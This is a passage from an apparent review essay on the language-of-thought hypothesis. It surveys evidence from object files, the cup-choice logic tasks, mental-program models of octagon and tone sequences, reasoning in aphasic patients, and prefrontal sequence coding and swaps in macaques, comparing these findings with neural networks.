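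| Discrete constituents | The phrase "pink square" can lose "square" and keep "pink", whereas in a picture one patch shows both |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same unit whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it |
| Predicate–argument structure | One part picks out a thing and another describes it, so that the whole can be true or false |
| Logical operators | There are units for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
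| Inferential promiscuity | The representations feed automatically into reasoning, without help from spoken language |
| Abstract content | A unit can mean "bottle" without specifying a shape or colour |

A format can count as a language of thought without having all six properties. The claim is that the properties cluster, so finding some makes the others more likely. This clustering would be surprising if there were no language of thought.

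Some of their evidence concerns object files, the records that the visual system keeps of individual objects as they move. People can track an object while its colour changes, or after they forget its colour. They may forget whether a book was open or closed and still remember its colour. They also make swap errors, in which they remember a feature correctly but attach it to the wrong object. For example, they may attach a numeral shown on one moving object to another that passed close by. You would expect these errors if each record had one part for the object and separate parts for its features. The records also seem to hold fairly abstract information. After seeing a picture of an apple on an object, people respond faster to the written word "apple" on the same object, but seeing "bread" doesn't speed up responses to "butter".

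Other evidence comes from a harder version of the two-cup task. In the original task, an animal sees that one cup is empty and goes to the other, which it could do without any logic. It might hold two unconnected expectations, "maybe here" and "maybe there", and drop the first when it sees the empty cup. The psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used four cups in two pairs, with one reward hidden in each pair. When one cup turns out to be empty, its partner must contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair has only a 50% chance of containing one. An animal with four unconnected expectations would have three left and choose the certain cup only a third of the time.

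Children aged three and five pass this test, but those aged two and a half pass only a version with two cups. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version, and olive baboons had more moderate success. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this as evidence that some animals combine "not" and "or". Success does show that an animal's expectations about the two cups in a pair are connected, but those expectations could still be graded. An animal that expects one reward in each pair could start half-confident in each cup, then shift all its confidence to the other cup when one turns out to be empty. It would then choose correctly without a discrete unit for "or".

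### Why critics were unconvinced

Of the thirty commentaries published with the article, the most damaging is probably by the philosophers Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery, who object to the inference itself. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind has many formats besides language-like ones, and that other formats may share some of the six properties. If so, finding a few of the properties doesn't show which format produced them. Attah and Machery also find the clustering patchy, counting four of the six properties in object files and three in automatic social judgements. They add that BERT, an early language model from Google, shows at least role-filler independence and predicate–argument structure in its outputs, so language-like properties can cluster in a neural network too.

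They also complain that the standards for some properties are too loose. Calling a swapped colour "the same unit in a new place" requires a way to tell when two units are the same, and the article doesn't give one. This matters because a symbol is by definition a unit that stays the same across contexts.

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, accepts that there is some sentence-like structure, but argues that perception itself is picture-like and that the evidence from object files concerns working memory, which recodes what perception delivers. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit real human thinking poorly, and that the hypothesis describes how thought ought to work. Another commentary, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), treats the hypothesis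 as a sometimes useful simplification of processes that do not fully meet its requirements. In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call it a "working hypothesis", which is much more modest than Fodor's claim that nothing else was plausible.

### Networks that behave systematically

Neural networks have since learned to do much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought would require symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks now compare well with people in the kinds of abilities once offered as evidence for symbols in the human mind.

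Language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data. One, for example, wrote a poem in the style of Shakespeare proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Their sentences are often new in structure as well as wording. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. The models' new sentences generally follow the rules of grammar, although some of the novelty could have come from mistakes.

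People also learn rules from very few examples, and until recently only models with built-in symbols could match this. Meta-learning is one method that closed much of the gap. It trains a network on a long series of small tasks, rather than on many examples of one task as in ordinary training. Each small task has a few examples to learn from and some new cases to solve, so training adjusts the network's weights towards solutions that also work on new cases. After such training, even small networks can infer rules in an invented language and combine them in new ways.

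People given these invented languages often make errors by using shortcuts that break the rules. Meta-learning networks reproduce the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do, which counts against the symbolic models as accounts of behaviour.

Griffiths and colleagues also describe ways in which neural networks fail to be systematic. Capital letters or spelling mistakes can change how a language model responds to a dangerous request, and image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. People have comparable weaknesses, such as judging an argument valid because they believe its conclusion, but the networks are less systematic overall.

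They propose settling the dispute with Marr's levels. Grammar and logic would belong at the computational level, where they describe the problem a mind has to solve. At the algorithmic level, something more like a neural network would approximate the solution. Similarly, the laws of arithmetic describe what a cash register must do, but nobody would expect to find them written inside it.

### Does the conclusion follow?

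The success of neural networks removes one argument for mental symbols, because systematic behaviour can't prove that people have symbols if a system without them can produce it. But a network may have learned to implement symbols during training, which is the other side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, and its behaviour alone can't rule this out. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility, and researchers have begun to look for symbolic structure inside language models. The transformer, the design behind most of these models, is also closer to classical computing than the networks of the 1980s were. It can use information at one position in a text to locate another position, much as a computer uses an address to find data in memory.

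A further difficulty is that language models learn from human writing, computer code and mathematics, all of which people produced using grammar, programming languages or notation. If a network learned to add by studying a calculator's printouts, its success would show that correct sums don't prove there are digits inside the machine that made them, but not that the calculator has none. Similarly, a network that imitates human writing weakens the argument from behaviour to symbols but does not show which mechanism the writers used.

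Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded an explanation of why minds are systematic. For a language model, part of the answer is that its training text was already systematic. The network's design doesn't guarantee systematic generalisation, since new architectures trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still failed to achieve it. Large models also need trillions of words, while a person learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million, and models limited to that amount perform worse.

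Children also hear systematic speech, so they could acquire some of their systematicity in the same way. But the first people to speak had nobody to imitate, and baboons solve the four-cup task without having learned any grammar. Evolution might have done for them what training does for networks, but that is still a guess. It is therefore a serious possibility that symbols describe the problem and not the mechanism, but the success of language models does not establish this.

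### Symbols on paper

Some connectionists go further and argue that exact symbol manipulation mostly happens outside the head. The 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* traces this idea to 1986 work by Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues. On this account, people are naturally good at recognising patterns but rather bad at logic, so they write symbols down to break a hard problem into steps small enough to see at a glance. With practice they can do some of the steps in their heads, but only approximately, and they remain prone to error.

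The essay's evidence is that formal reasoning is hard even for people with the relevant knowledge. In an experiment by its author, participants worked through examples of cyclic groups, mathematical systems in which counting wraps around as the hours do on a clock. They then performed close to chance on questions about the general rules. Experts produced many flawed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, before a language model found a counterexample in 2026. Even on simpler material, adults who have just learned it may give the systematic answer only 70–90% of the time.

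Recent AI systems fit the account fairly well. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad reasoned in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and reached the silver-medal standard. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The essay concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure helped, though a year of other improvements could also explain the difference. According to the essay, formal notation is still useful to these systems as a tool for thinking and checking, just as equations and algebra software are useful to a mathematician.

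Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered the evidence from human error by attributing mistakes to limited memory and attention. Both sides also cite the fact that people reason better with pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the paper relieves an overloaded memory so that the symbol system in the head can operate, while the connectionists think the paper supplies the symbol system. It is hard to decide between these explanations from behaviour alone.

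The connectionist reading is more convincing for algebra than for everyday thought. Students need years of practice to manipulate equations reliably, but children understand that "Mary loves John" differs from "John loves Mary" without writing anything down, so the brain must already have some way to distinguish the two thoughts. Paper also doesn't supply everything that a stored program would need. When someone does long division by hand, the page usually holds only the digits, and the brain stores the procedure in some form.

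## Human perception of shapes and sequences as short programs

One proposal is that the brain stores procedures, such as the one for long division, in a format that resembles computer code. Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symbols and mental programs* that people have several internal languages, for domains such as geometry, music and mathematics. Each language has a few basic instructions, called primitives, and ways to chain them, repeat them and put one repetition inside another. On this view, a person who sees a zigzag or follows a rhythm has found a short program that would reproduce it.

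By "program" they mean a string of instructions that the brain can expand into a series of operations, such as those for drawing a square. This is close to the strict sense of the word, so the claim is bold. They also suspect that only humans have such programs. *Homo erectus* scratched a zigzag into a shell in Java about 540,000 years ago, whereas other primates don't draw such figures spontaneously, even after years of living with people and having access to pencils.

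### Minimum description length

An internal language of this kind gives every pattern a complexity. The minimum description length of a pattern x is the length of the shortest expression e that produces it:

K(x) = min { length(e) : e produces x }

In *The language of geometry*, Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed a language for describing the path of a dot that visits the eight corners of an octagon. Its main primitive instructions are steps of one or two corners in either direction, a jump to the opposite corner, and reflections in four axes. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the length of an expression. Repeating an instruction n times adds only an amount proportional to log n, so the expression is always shorter than if the instruction were written out each time.

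Suppose the corners are numbered 1 to 8 clockwise. The last column gives the share of wrong guesses adults made when predicting each type of sequence.

| Order of corners | Shortest description | Length | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Step +1, eight times | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1 8 2 7 3 6 4 5 (zigzag) | Reflect, four times, moving the start by +1 each time | 7 | 15% |
| 1 3 5 7 2 4 6 8 (two squares) | Step +2, four times; do all that twice, moving the start by +1 | 8 | 23.5% |
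| 1 2 6 4 7 8 5 3 (scrambled) | A list of every move | 16 | 59.5% |

Visiting the corners in order takes one instruction and a count. Tracing two squares takes one repeat inside another. The scrambled order has nothing to repeat, so its description has to list each move.

The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence in a general-purpose programming language. No algorithm can compute this length for every sequence, but a computer can search for the shortest program in a language as small as this one.

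If people store the shortest description, their errors should depend on its length and not on the number of positions, which is eight in every row. Amalric and colleagues tested this on 23 French adults, who saw the start of a sequence and then repeatedly guessed the dot's next position over two rounds of the octagon. Across sequences, errors correlated with description length (rank correlation 0.75). The correlation was only 0.51 when description length was measured in a version of the language without reflections.

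People also made mistakes where the theory predicted they would. In the two-squares sequence, the dot leaves the first square at the fifth position, and 76% of guesses for that position were wrong. Most people who guessed wrong took another step of +2, which would have returned the dot to where it started. Five-year-olds showed a weaker version of the overall pattern. So did members of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people, who had little schooling and whose language has few words for geometry. School geometry therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

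### Detecting a wrong tone

In *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues simplified the octagon language to describe sequences of two tones, A and B. Its only primitives are "stay" and "switch", which it can still repeat and nest. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have the same description length because each needs two instructions and two one-digit repetition counts.

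The team played each sequence until it was familiar, then occasionally replaced one tone with the other. Someone with a poor memory of the sequence should be slower to notice the change or miss it. In the first experiment, with ten sequences of 16 tones, a combined score for speed and accuracy correlated almost perfectly with description length (r = 0.98). For the most complex sequences, people noticed as few as 41% of the wrong tones.

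Four of these sequences were an especially good test because they sound very different but have equally long descriptions. One alternated on every tone, and the others switched after every two, four or eight tones. People did about equally well on all four.

The effect shrank with shorter sequences. The correlation was 0.63 for 12 tones, and with six tones it disappeared once the team excluded AAAAAA. Planton and colleagues suggest that six tones fit into working memory without compression. This is plausible, but it means that short sequences are a weak test of the theory. The rarity of the tone-to-tone transition created by the wrong tone did predict performance on short sequences, so people were also picking up simple statistics.

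The language predicted performance better than six rival measures of complexity in a comparison that accounted for differences between participants. Its lead was much smaller in a simple comparison of average scores. The language's correlation with performance was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for a measure that counts changes within stretches of every length and doesn't use programs.

### Squares, people and baboons

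Shapes provide a different test from sequences, because the viewer sees all the parts at once. In a 2021 experiment by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, which Dehaene and colleagues describe, people saw six four-sided figures. Five were the same shape at different sizes and rotations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The team used 11 basic shapes, from squares to completely irregular figures, and always moved the corner by an equivalent amount. People found the odd one out far more easily when the basic shape had parallel sides, equal sides or right angles. So did preschoolers and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling.

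Twenty baboons learned the same task with other pictures, such as flowers, and then moved on to the four-sided figures. They improved with practice, but squares never became easier for them than irregular shapes.

The team compared a symbolic model, which listed discrete properties such as whether two sides are parallel, with a convolutional network, a type of artificial network for recognising images. The symbolic model predicted the errors of educated adults, and the convolutional network predicted those of the baboons. A mixture of the two worked best for preschoolers and unschooled adults. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that all primates can use a visual strategy and that only humans add a symbolic one. But education seems to shift people towards the symbolic strategy, so experience could explain some of the gap between people and baboons.

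A list of properties is also not a program, but later experiments came closer to testing for one. They used a richer language that can also draw circles and spirals. In that language, the complexity of "a circle of squares" should equal the complexity of a circle plus that of a square, plus some extra complexity for nesting one in the other. The time people took to memorise and choose shapes followed rules like this one. In the talk *Dissecting the Language of Thought Hypothesis across Marr's Levels*, Sablé-Meyer reported that geometric features also influence how people blind from birth perceive shapes. In brain recordings, the response to these features differed in time and place from ordinary visual processing. That supports a separate system for geometry but doesn't show what format it uses.

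Other comparisons with monkeys support the same conclusion. Macaques needed thousands of trials to learn to repeat sequences of up to four positions, and they did no better when the positions formed a simple pattern. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues taught people and macaques to associate pictures with labels, always presenting each pair in the same order. When the researchers reversed the order, the brains of 31 people still responded to wrong pairings, while the brains of two monkeys responded to them only in the order they had learned. A label that works in both directions is more like a word than like a bell that signals food. Two monkeys is a very small sample, though, and Dehaene and colleagues acknowledge that a few macaque studies of nested sequences conflict with their view.

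### Does the brain store the description?

The length of a description can predict how hard a sequence is to remember even if the brain doesn't store that description. For example, the size of a compressed audio file might well predict how hard a tune is to remember, but that wouldn't show that the listener's brain contains the file. Any system that exploits repetition will process repetitive sequences more easily. In Marr's terms, minimum description length might belong to the computational level, which describes what the brain computes, without specifying the algorithm it uses.

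The best reply comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures neurons' magnetic fields from outside the head with millisecond precision. In *Mental compression of spatial sequences in human working memory*, Al Roumi, Marti and colleagues (2021) recorded people as they watched octagon sequences. As the dot traced a square, a decoder could distinguish the first corner from the second, third and fourth. The count restarted after every four positions when the sequence was two squares and after every two when it was a zigzag, as the programs predict. The decoder could also identify whether a jump was part of a rotation or a reflection, even when the jump was physically identical and only the rest of the sequence differed.

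These results are much harder to explain by difficulty alone. They suggest that the brain represents the groups and operations that the theory describes. But the evidence comes only from decoding, and nobody has tested the effect of altering the count. A person whose internal count was made to skip from two to four should expect the dot to leave the square one corner early. A network that had learned to group events in fours might also produce such a count without storing an expression that means "repeat four times".

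The choice of primitives is another weak point, because description length depends on the language. If the octagon language had a primitive meaning "1 2 6 4 7 8 5 3", the scrambled order in the table would become the simplest. Researchers have adjusted their languages to fit the data. Amalric and colleagues could match the children's errors only by assuming that the children rarely used nested repeats or the jump to the opposite corner. Planton and colleagues found that ABBAABABBAAB was harder than its short description implied, and their language fit the data better when they banned descriptions that split a run of identical tones.

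Still, the adjustments were modest. For adults, the octagon model had one adjustable number, and it predicted the locations of errors better than a baseline with eight, one for each sequence. The tone experiments reused the primitives from the octagon work. They also covered every possible pattern of six tones, and every pattern of eight with equal numbers of A and B, so the researchers couldn't have picked favourable ones at those lengths. The theory is therefore unlikely to fit only because of clever choices, but the brain may not have exactly these primitives, since a somewhat different set might fit the results equally well.

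A neural network might also explain the same behaviour without explicit programs. The convolutional network's failure to match educated adults is evidence only against that type of network, not against others such as the meta-learning networks that reproduce human errors in invented languages. Dehaene and colleagues accept that grammars are hard to build from neurons and that networks are better suited to some features of human concepts, such as their graded boundaries. In 2022 they could reply that networks often failed at nested grammar, arithmetic and geometry, but AI's results at the Mathematical Olympiad have since made that reply much weaker.

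A better reply is that people can continue a new octagon sequence after seeing only three to five positions, which a theory of short programs explains naturally. A network could learn to do this too, but only after suitable training, and its designers would then have to find out whether it had learned something like the octagon language. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledge that the neural code for human symbols "remains to be found".

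### Running a program in the head

Researchers can avoid guessing which program people use by teaching them one. *Reasoning with programs in replay* (Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 29 people who had spent two days memorising 12 objects, the links between them and an operation for each object. A "swap" changed one feature of a cartoon face and led to the next object. A "branch" left the face unchanged and used one of the face's features to determine the next object.

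On the third day, each trial showed a starting object and a face, and people had up to 20 seconds to work through the steps in their heads. For example, a trial might start with a newspaper and a face wearing a crown. The newspaper means "swap the hat", so the crown becomes a fedora. The next object is a spaceship, which means "branch on the hat". A fedora leads to a piano, whereas a crown would have led to a key. The program ended after three or four operations, and people then answered questions about the objects and faces they had worked through.

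They made more errors about objects when the program had more branches, and more errors about faces when it had more swaps.

The team used MEG to look for replay, the rapid reactivation of a sequence from memory. Researchers first saw replay in sleeping animals, whose place cells fired again in the order of an earlier journey. During the reasoning period, the activity patterns for objects on the correct path reappeared about 80 milliseconds apart, but only in trials that people then answered correctly. Patterns for an object's operation followed the object's own pattern within about 60 milliseconds, first for "swap" or "branch" and then for the feature concerned. The decoders could identify these operations even for objects they had not been trained on, so they weren't relying only on how particular objects looked.

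About 110 to 120 milliseconds after a swap began to replay, the new feature of the face, which was the result of the swap, was more detectable than the old one. Branches, which don't change the face, produced no such effect. This order, an instruction followed by its result, is roughly what you would expect from a system executing a program.

Veselic and colleagues say that their results suggest, but do not prove, that replay helps to run the program. The decoders for facial features were right only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replay also ran mostly backwards, from later objects to earlier ones, which is at least as consistent with rehearsal or learning as with running the program.

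"Program" here means a path through memorised instructions, some of them conditional. People reused the same 12 instructions in about 42 different paths on average. We already knew that people can follow instructions, such as recipes. The experiment gives some evidence of how the brain might do this, but it doesn't show whether people run a program to see a square, or whether the instructions sit in a separate memory or in the connections between the patterns for objects and operations.

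### Reasoning without the language system

The people in the replay experiment might have talked themselves through the steps in English. Many philosophers and linguists have thought that all complex reasoning is done in language. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with brain scans and with two patients who had largely lost their language.

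The researchers first located each volunteer's language areas by comparing the response to sentences with the response to strings of made-up words. The volunteers then did up to three reasoning tasks. In one, they had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Each rule could be written as a short computer program. In another, they had to decide whether a conclusion followed from two statements, and in the third, which of four patterns broke a rule.

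Sentences raised activity in the language areas about 1.55% more than made-up words did, while working out a rule raised it only 0.26% more than applying a known one. Activity there was no higher for hard logical arguments than for easy ones, or for hard patterns than for easy ones. Both hard and easy arguments did activate these areas, because people had to read them.

The two patients had severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They had great trouble working out who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one found 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, both normal for their age. On a standard test of visual patterns they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average.

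Two patients is a small sample, but such severe cases are rare, and the scans are consistent with their results. Neither patient did the verbal arguments, so the evidence that deduction can survive without language is less direct than the evidence that rule-finding can. Both had spoken English for decades before their injuries, so language may still be necessary for learning to reason, even if adults can then reason without it.

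The results count strongly against the view that adults reason logically in English or any other spoken language. They don't count against Fodor's hypothesis, which doesn't require thought to be in a spoken language, but they limit what its defenders can infer from speech. If logical reasoning happens outside the brain's language areas, we need separate evidence about its format.

Dehaene's proposal fits these findings quite well. Octagon sequences also did not activate the language areas, and Kean and colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning use different networks, as you might expect if people have several internal languages. It is unclear how such languages would work together. Tabbane (2025) has begun to test this in *Working Memory Integrates Geometrical Temporal Languages*, using sequences that combine patterns in space and time. But separate networks don't have to contain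 languages. Kean and colleagues point out that people might instead reason with spatial models of a situation or with templates from past experience, and their experiments don't distinguish these formats from symbols.

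## Monkeys that reorder a remembered sequence

In the replay experiment, researchers recorded people's brain activity from outside the head, where the signals of large numbers of neurons blur together. In monkeys, researchers can record from individual neurons during a similar but simpler task. The monkeys remember a few locations in order, then report them forwards or backwards. This requires working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number while you dial it. The recordings come from the frontal cortex, mostly its front part, the prefrontal cortex.

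### A ring for each position

In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2022), Xie, Hu and colleagues showed two macaques two or three dots, one after another, at different places on a ring of six locations. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys had to look at the same places in the same order. The team used two-photon imaging to record 3,609 neurons in one monkey and 1,716 in the other, one small patch of tissue at a time.

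A brain could store each such sequence as a separate pattern, which would take 120 patterns for three dots (6 × 5 × 4). Or it could build each memory from parts, one for each combination of location and position in the list, which researchers call the rank. That would take only 18 parts (6 × 3).

The team estimated how each neuron's activity late in the delay depended on each of the 18 combinations of rank and location. For each rank, they then looked for the directions in population activity along which the six locations differed most, and found that two were enough. These two directions formed a subspace, a small set of directions that carries one kind of information. Within it, the six locations lay on a ring, as they did on the screen. The three subspaces were nearly at right angles to one another, so the location at one rank barely affected the reading of the location at another. The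 ring was largest for the first rank and smallest for the third.

The subspaces draw on overlapping groups of neurons. About a third of the neurons contributed to each subspace, and many contributed to more than one, preferring different locations in each. One cell responded most to location 6 at the first rank, to locations 4 and 5 at the second, and to locations 3 and 4 at the third. The separation between ranks is therefore visible only in the activity of the whole population.

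A decoder trained on every sequence but one could read the locations in the sequence left out. Decoders trained on two-dot sequences also worked on three-dot sequences, and vice versa. They even worked on trials in which the monkey got one rank right and the others wrong, which suggests that the ranks can fail independently. Xie and colleagues describe this as generalisation to novel sequences, but the monkeys had practised these sequences, which were missing only from the decoder's training data. They leave unpractised sequences to future research. The first location was decodable in 30 of 33 patches of tissue, and later ones in only 21.

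The geometry fits the monkeys' mistakes quite well. When they chose a wrong location, it was usually next to the right one, and neighbouring locations are close together on the ring. When they confused the order, they usually swapped adjacent ranks, more often late in the list. The subspaces for the second and third ranks overlapped most, those for the first and second overlapped less, and those for the first and third overlapped least.

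### Binding a location to a rank

The memory of locations a, b and c is approximately a sum with one term for each rank:

activity = λ₁Q₁u(a) + λ₂Q₂u(b) + λ₃Q₃u(c)

Here u(a) is a pair of numbers that gives a's place on a ring, and every rank uses the same ring. Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are tables of weights that each turn this pair into a different pattern across all the neurons. λ₁ to λ₃ set the size of the ring at each rank. In the first monkey, the similarity between this model and the data was 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 for the three ranks, where 1 would be a perfect match. The second monkey's data showed the same structure for two dots but less clearly for three.

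This is Paul Smolensky's tensor product in a different notation. Its general form is:

memory = item₁ ⊗ role₁ + item₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

The roles here are ranks in the sequence, rather than agent and patient as in "John loves Mary". Xie and colleagues cite Smolensky's 1990 paper and suggest that prefrontal activity may "implement vector symbolic architectures and tensor-product representations". Researchers have since fitted the same formula to language models.

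For example, suppose a monkey sees a dot at (2, 1) and then one at (−1, 2), measured from the centre of the screen. Let the vector for the first rank be (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for the second (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles. Multiplying each location by its rank and adding the results gives these values for four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) at the first rank | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
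| (−1, 2) at the second rank | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Memory (sum) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

Multiplying the memory by the vector for the first rank reads back the first location. Units 1 and 2 give 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, and units 3 and 4 give 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 1. The answer is (2, 1), and the second location has cancelled out.

It cancels only because the two rank vectors are at right angles. If the second were (1, 0), the same calculation would give (1.4, 2.2), which is the correct location shifted part of the way towards the other one. With some noise, a monkey would sometimes look at the second location first. This example exaggerates the overlap, but it shows why overlapping subspaces should produce errors in the order of recall.

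The formula describes a way for the brain to bind items to positions, which the fly's compass lacks. The locations still aren't symbols, because they lie on a ring and errors shift to neighbouring locations. The neural code for a location also changes with its rank in the sequence. A decoder trained to read locations at one rank hardly works at another, and only the layout of the ring stays the same.

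Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, did find a code that represents a location the same way whatever its rank. They recorded 6,790 neurons in three macaques with electrodes, which follow fast changes better than imaging does. Each location first appeared in a shared sensory subspace and then in the subspace for its rank. The shared code faded about 300 milliseconds after the dot disappeared, so it seems to help enter locations into memory rather than store them.

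### A swap in two steps

Chen and colleagues' monkeys reported sequences forwards in some sessions and backwards in others, so they could prepare for the required order. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead used visual cues to tell two macaques which order to use. When the cue indicated the original order, the locations stayed in their rank subspaces. When it indicated the reverse, the locations swapped rank subspaces, passing through two temporary subspaces.

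According to Tian, in Xinhua's *Chinese Scientists Unveil Neural Mechanisms of Sequence Sorting in Macaque Monkeys' Brain* (2024), this is not a direct exchange. Each rank subspace passes its location to a temporary one, clears, and then receives the other location from the other temporary subspace. A programmer could write the same procedure like this:

| Stage | In code | In the frontal cortex |
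|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | first = 5; second = 2 | Location 5 is in the first rank subspace and location 2 in the second |
| Step one | temp1 = first; temp2 = second | Each location moves to its own temporary subspace, and the rank subspaces clear |
| Step two | first = temp2; second = temp1 | Each location moves to the other rank subspace |

Programmers usually swap two values using one temporary variable, which requires copying them one after the other. A second temporary variable lets both values move at the same time, as the two remembered locations apparently do in the monkeys.

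Swapping two items doesn't require temporary storage. *Computing in permutation groups without memory* (2013) treats the swap as a program that uses only the two original variables. With the numbers 5 and 2, you can replace the first with the sum (7 and 2), then the second with the difference (7 and 5), then the first with the difference (2 and 5). A monkey could also leave both locations where they are in memory and read the second one first. The temporary subspaces point to one of several procedures that would produce the same behaviour, so they are evidence about the algorithm, in Marr's terms.

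The comparison with code fails in other ways. Neural activity is graded and noisy, whereas a computer copies a number exactly. Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, found that when monkeys confused two remembered colours, they had stored both correctly and then selected the wrong one.

A more important difference is that a line of code works on whatever its variables contain, and a programmer can change it. The monkeys' swap involved locations and a cue whose meaning they had learned in training. Tian and colleagues describe the neural response to the cue as a signal that triggers the sorting, much as pressing a button on a pocket calculator triggers a calculation. They call the whole arrangement a "symbolic system for mental programming", but "algorithm" would be a better word than "program", because the recordings show ordered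 steps and no sign of a stored instruction that the brain could edit.

A circuit with fixed wiring could do a good deal of reordering. In *On neural circuits of working memory sequence permutation*, Bien, Zuo and Zhang (2026) designed a model with memory slots made of continuous attractors, like the fly's ring, and a separate control module that triggers swaps between them. Any reordering can be done as a series of two-item swaps, so the model needs only a few basic operations. Adding connections between slots can reduce the number of swaps. With four slots, a circuit that links every pair needs six connections and can reverse the list in two swaps, while one that links only neighbours needs three connections but takes six swaps. A closely related model, in *Towards a mental programming neural circuit*, produced responses similar to those of the monkeys' neurons. That makes the mechanism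 plausible, but other designs may also work. For example, *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* simulates forward and backward tasks of this kind by treating planning as inference.

### A rhythm that may direct the binding

In *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that the theta rhythm directs the first location to the first rank subspace and the second location to the second. Theta is a rise and fall in the combined electrical activity of the cells around an electrode, repeating four to eight times a second.

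In two macaques, the strength of the theta rhythm briefly reflected each dot's location, whatever its rank, while the timing of spikes depended on rank. Neurons that fired more closely in step with theta just after the first dot contributed more to the first rank subspace, as measured later in the delay, and those that did so after the second dot contributed more to the second. When the monkeys made mistakes, this relationship broke down for the second dot. The relationship was also present in sequences of three dots.

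Fang and colleagues suggest that slow rhythms may carry the rule while spikes carry the items it applies to. But they didn't alter the theta rhythm, so it could also be a by-product of whatever process directs the reordering.

### How people plan a word

Speaking also requires the brain to hold several items in order. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from two people whose speech was impaired by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Both had electrodes in their brains for a trial of devices that turn attempted speech into text. They heard nonsense words such as "KahNahSH", waited for a signal and then tried to say them.

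Before they began, activity in parts of the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, already carried all three consonants. A sum similar to the monkeys' described it:

activity = p₁β₁ + p₂β₂ + p₃β₃

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one consonant at one position. With four possible consonants at each of three positions, this takes 12 patterns instead of one for each of the 64 possible words. In one participant's best area, the sum explained 57% of the variation in averaged activity that the team had not used to fit it, but only 13% of the variation in single attempts.

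Unlike in the monkeys, the positions shared directions. A decoder trained on the third consonant could also tell second consonants apart. In the same area, the patterns for one consonant at the second and third positions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If the two patterns had been identical, the sum of the patterns in a sequence would have lost the order. Sharing directions makes the code harder to read with a linear decoder, but Abramovich Krasa and colleagues suggest that it suits speech because neighbouring sounds blend into each other.

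The plan mostly covered only the first word. When one participant prepared the same four syllables as either one long word or two short ones, the last two syllables were easier to decode in the long word. Before a sequence of three real words, only the first word was clearly decodable. The additive formula therefore applies to people as well as monkeys, but separate slots at right angles may be specific to some brain areas or tasks, or may result from training. The participants may also have planned one word at a time because they spoke slowly.

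### How much comes from the methods and the training

The sums look neat partly because of how researchers analyse the data. Xie and colleagues' regression has one term for each location at each rank and none for particular pairs of locations, so its result must be a sum. The tests on left-out sequences are better evidence, because they could have failed. Fang and colleagues used a mathematical step that forces the memory subspaces to be at right angles, so the right angles in their analysis come from the method.

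How researchers describe neural activity can also affect their conclusions. *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (2023) describes how two teams analysed the same monkey recordings and disagreed about whether the brain compresses irrelevant information. One team had described the activity relative to the stimulus and the other relative to the monkey's response.

Movement between subspaces also needn't mean that an animal is manipulating anything. Pu, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Prefrontal neuronal dynamics in the absence of task execution*, found that patterns of prefrontal activity rotate even in untrained monkeys that are only looking at familiar stimuli. Some features of the rotation barely changed after the monkeys learned a memory task. The swap is harder to explain this way, because whether the locations moved between subspaces depended on the cue.

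Most people can repeat three digits backwards on the first try, but the review *The prefrontal cortex* reports that rhesus monkeys needed over three months of daily practice to carry out a three-move plan correctly on 90% of trials. Training that long could build a circuit just for that task. In *Non-human primates can flexibly learn serial sequences and reorder context-dependent object sequences*, monkeys that had learned an order of objects sometimes swapped two of them in advance when the context changed. They were more likely to do this the better they knew the original order, so the ability seems to depend on long-term memory as well as a temporary store.

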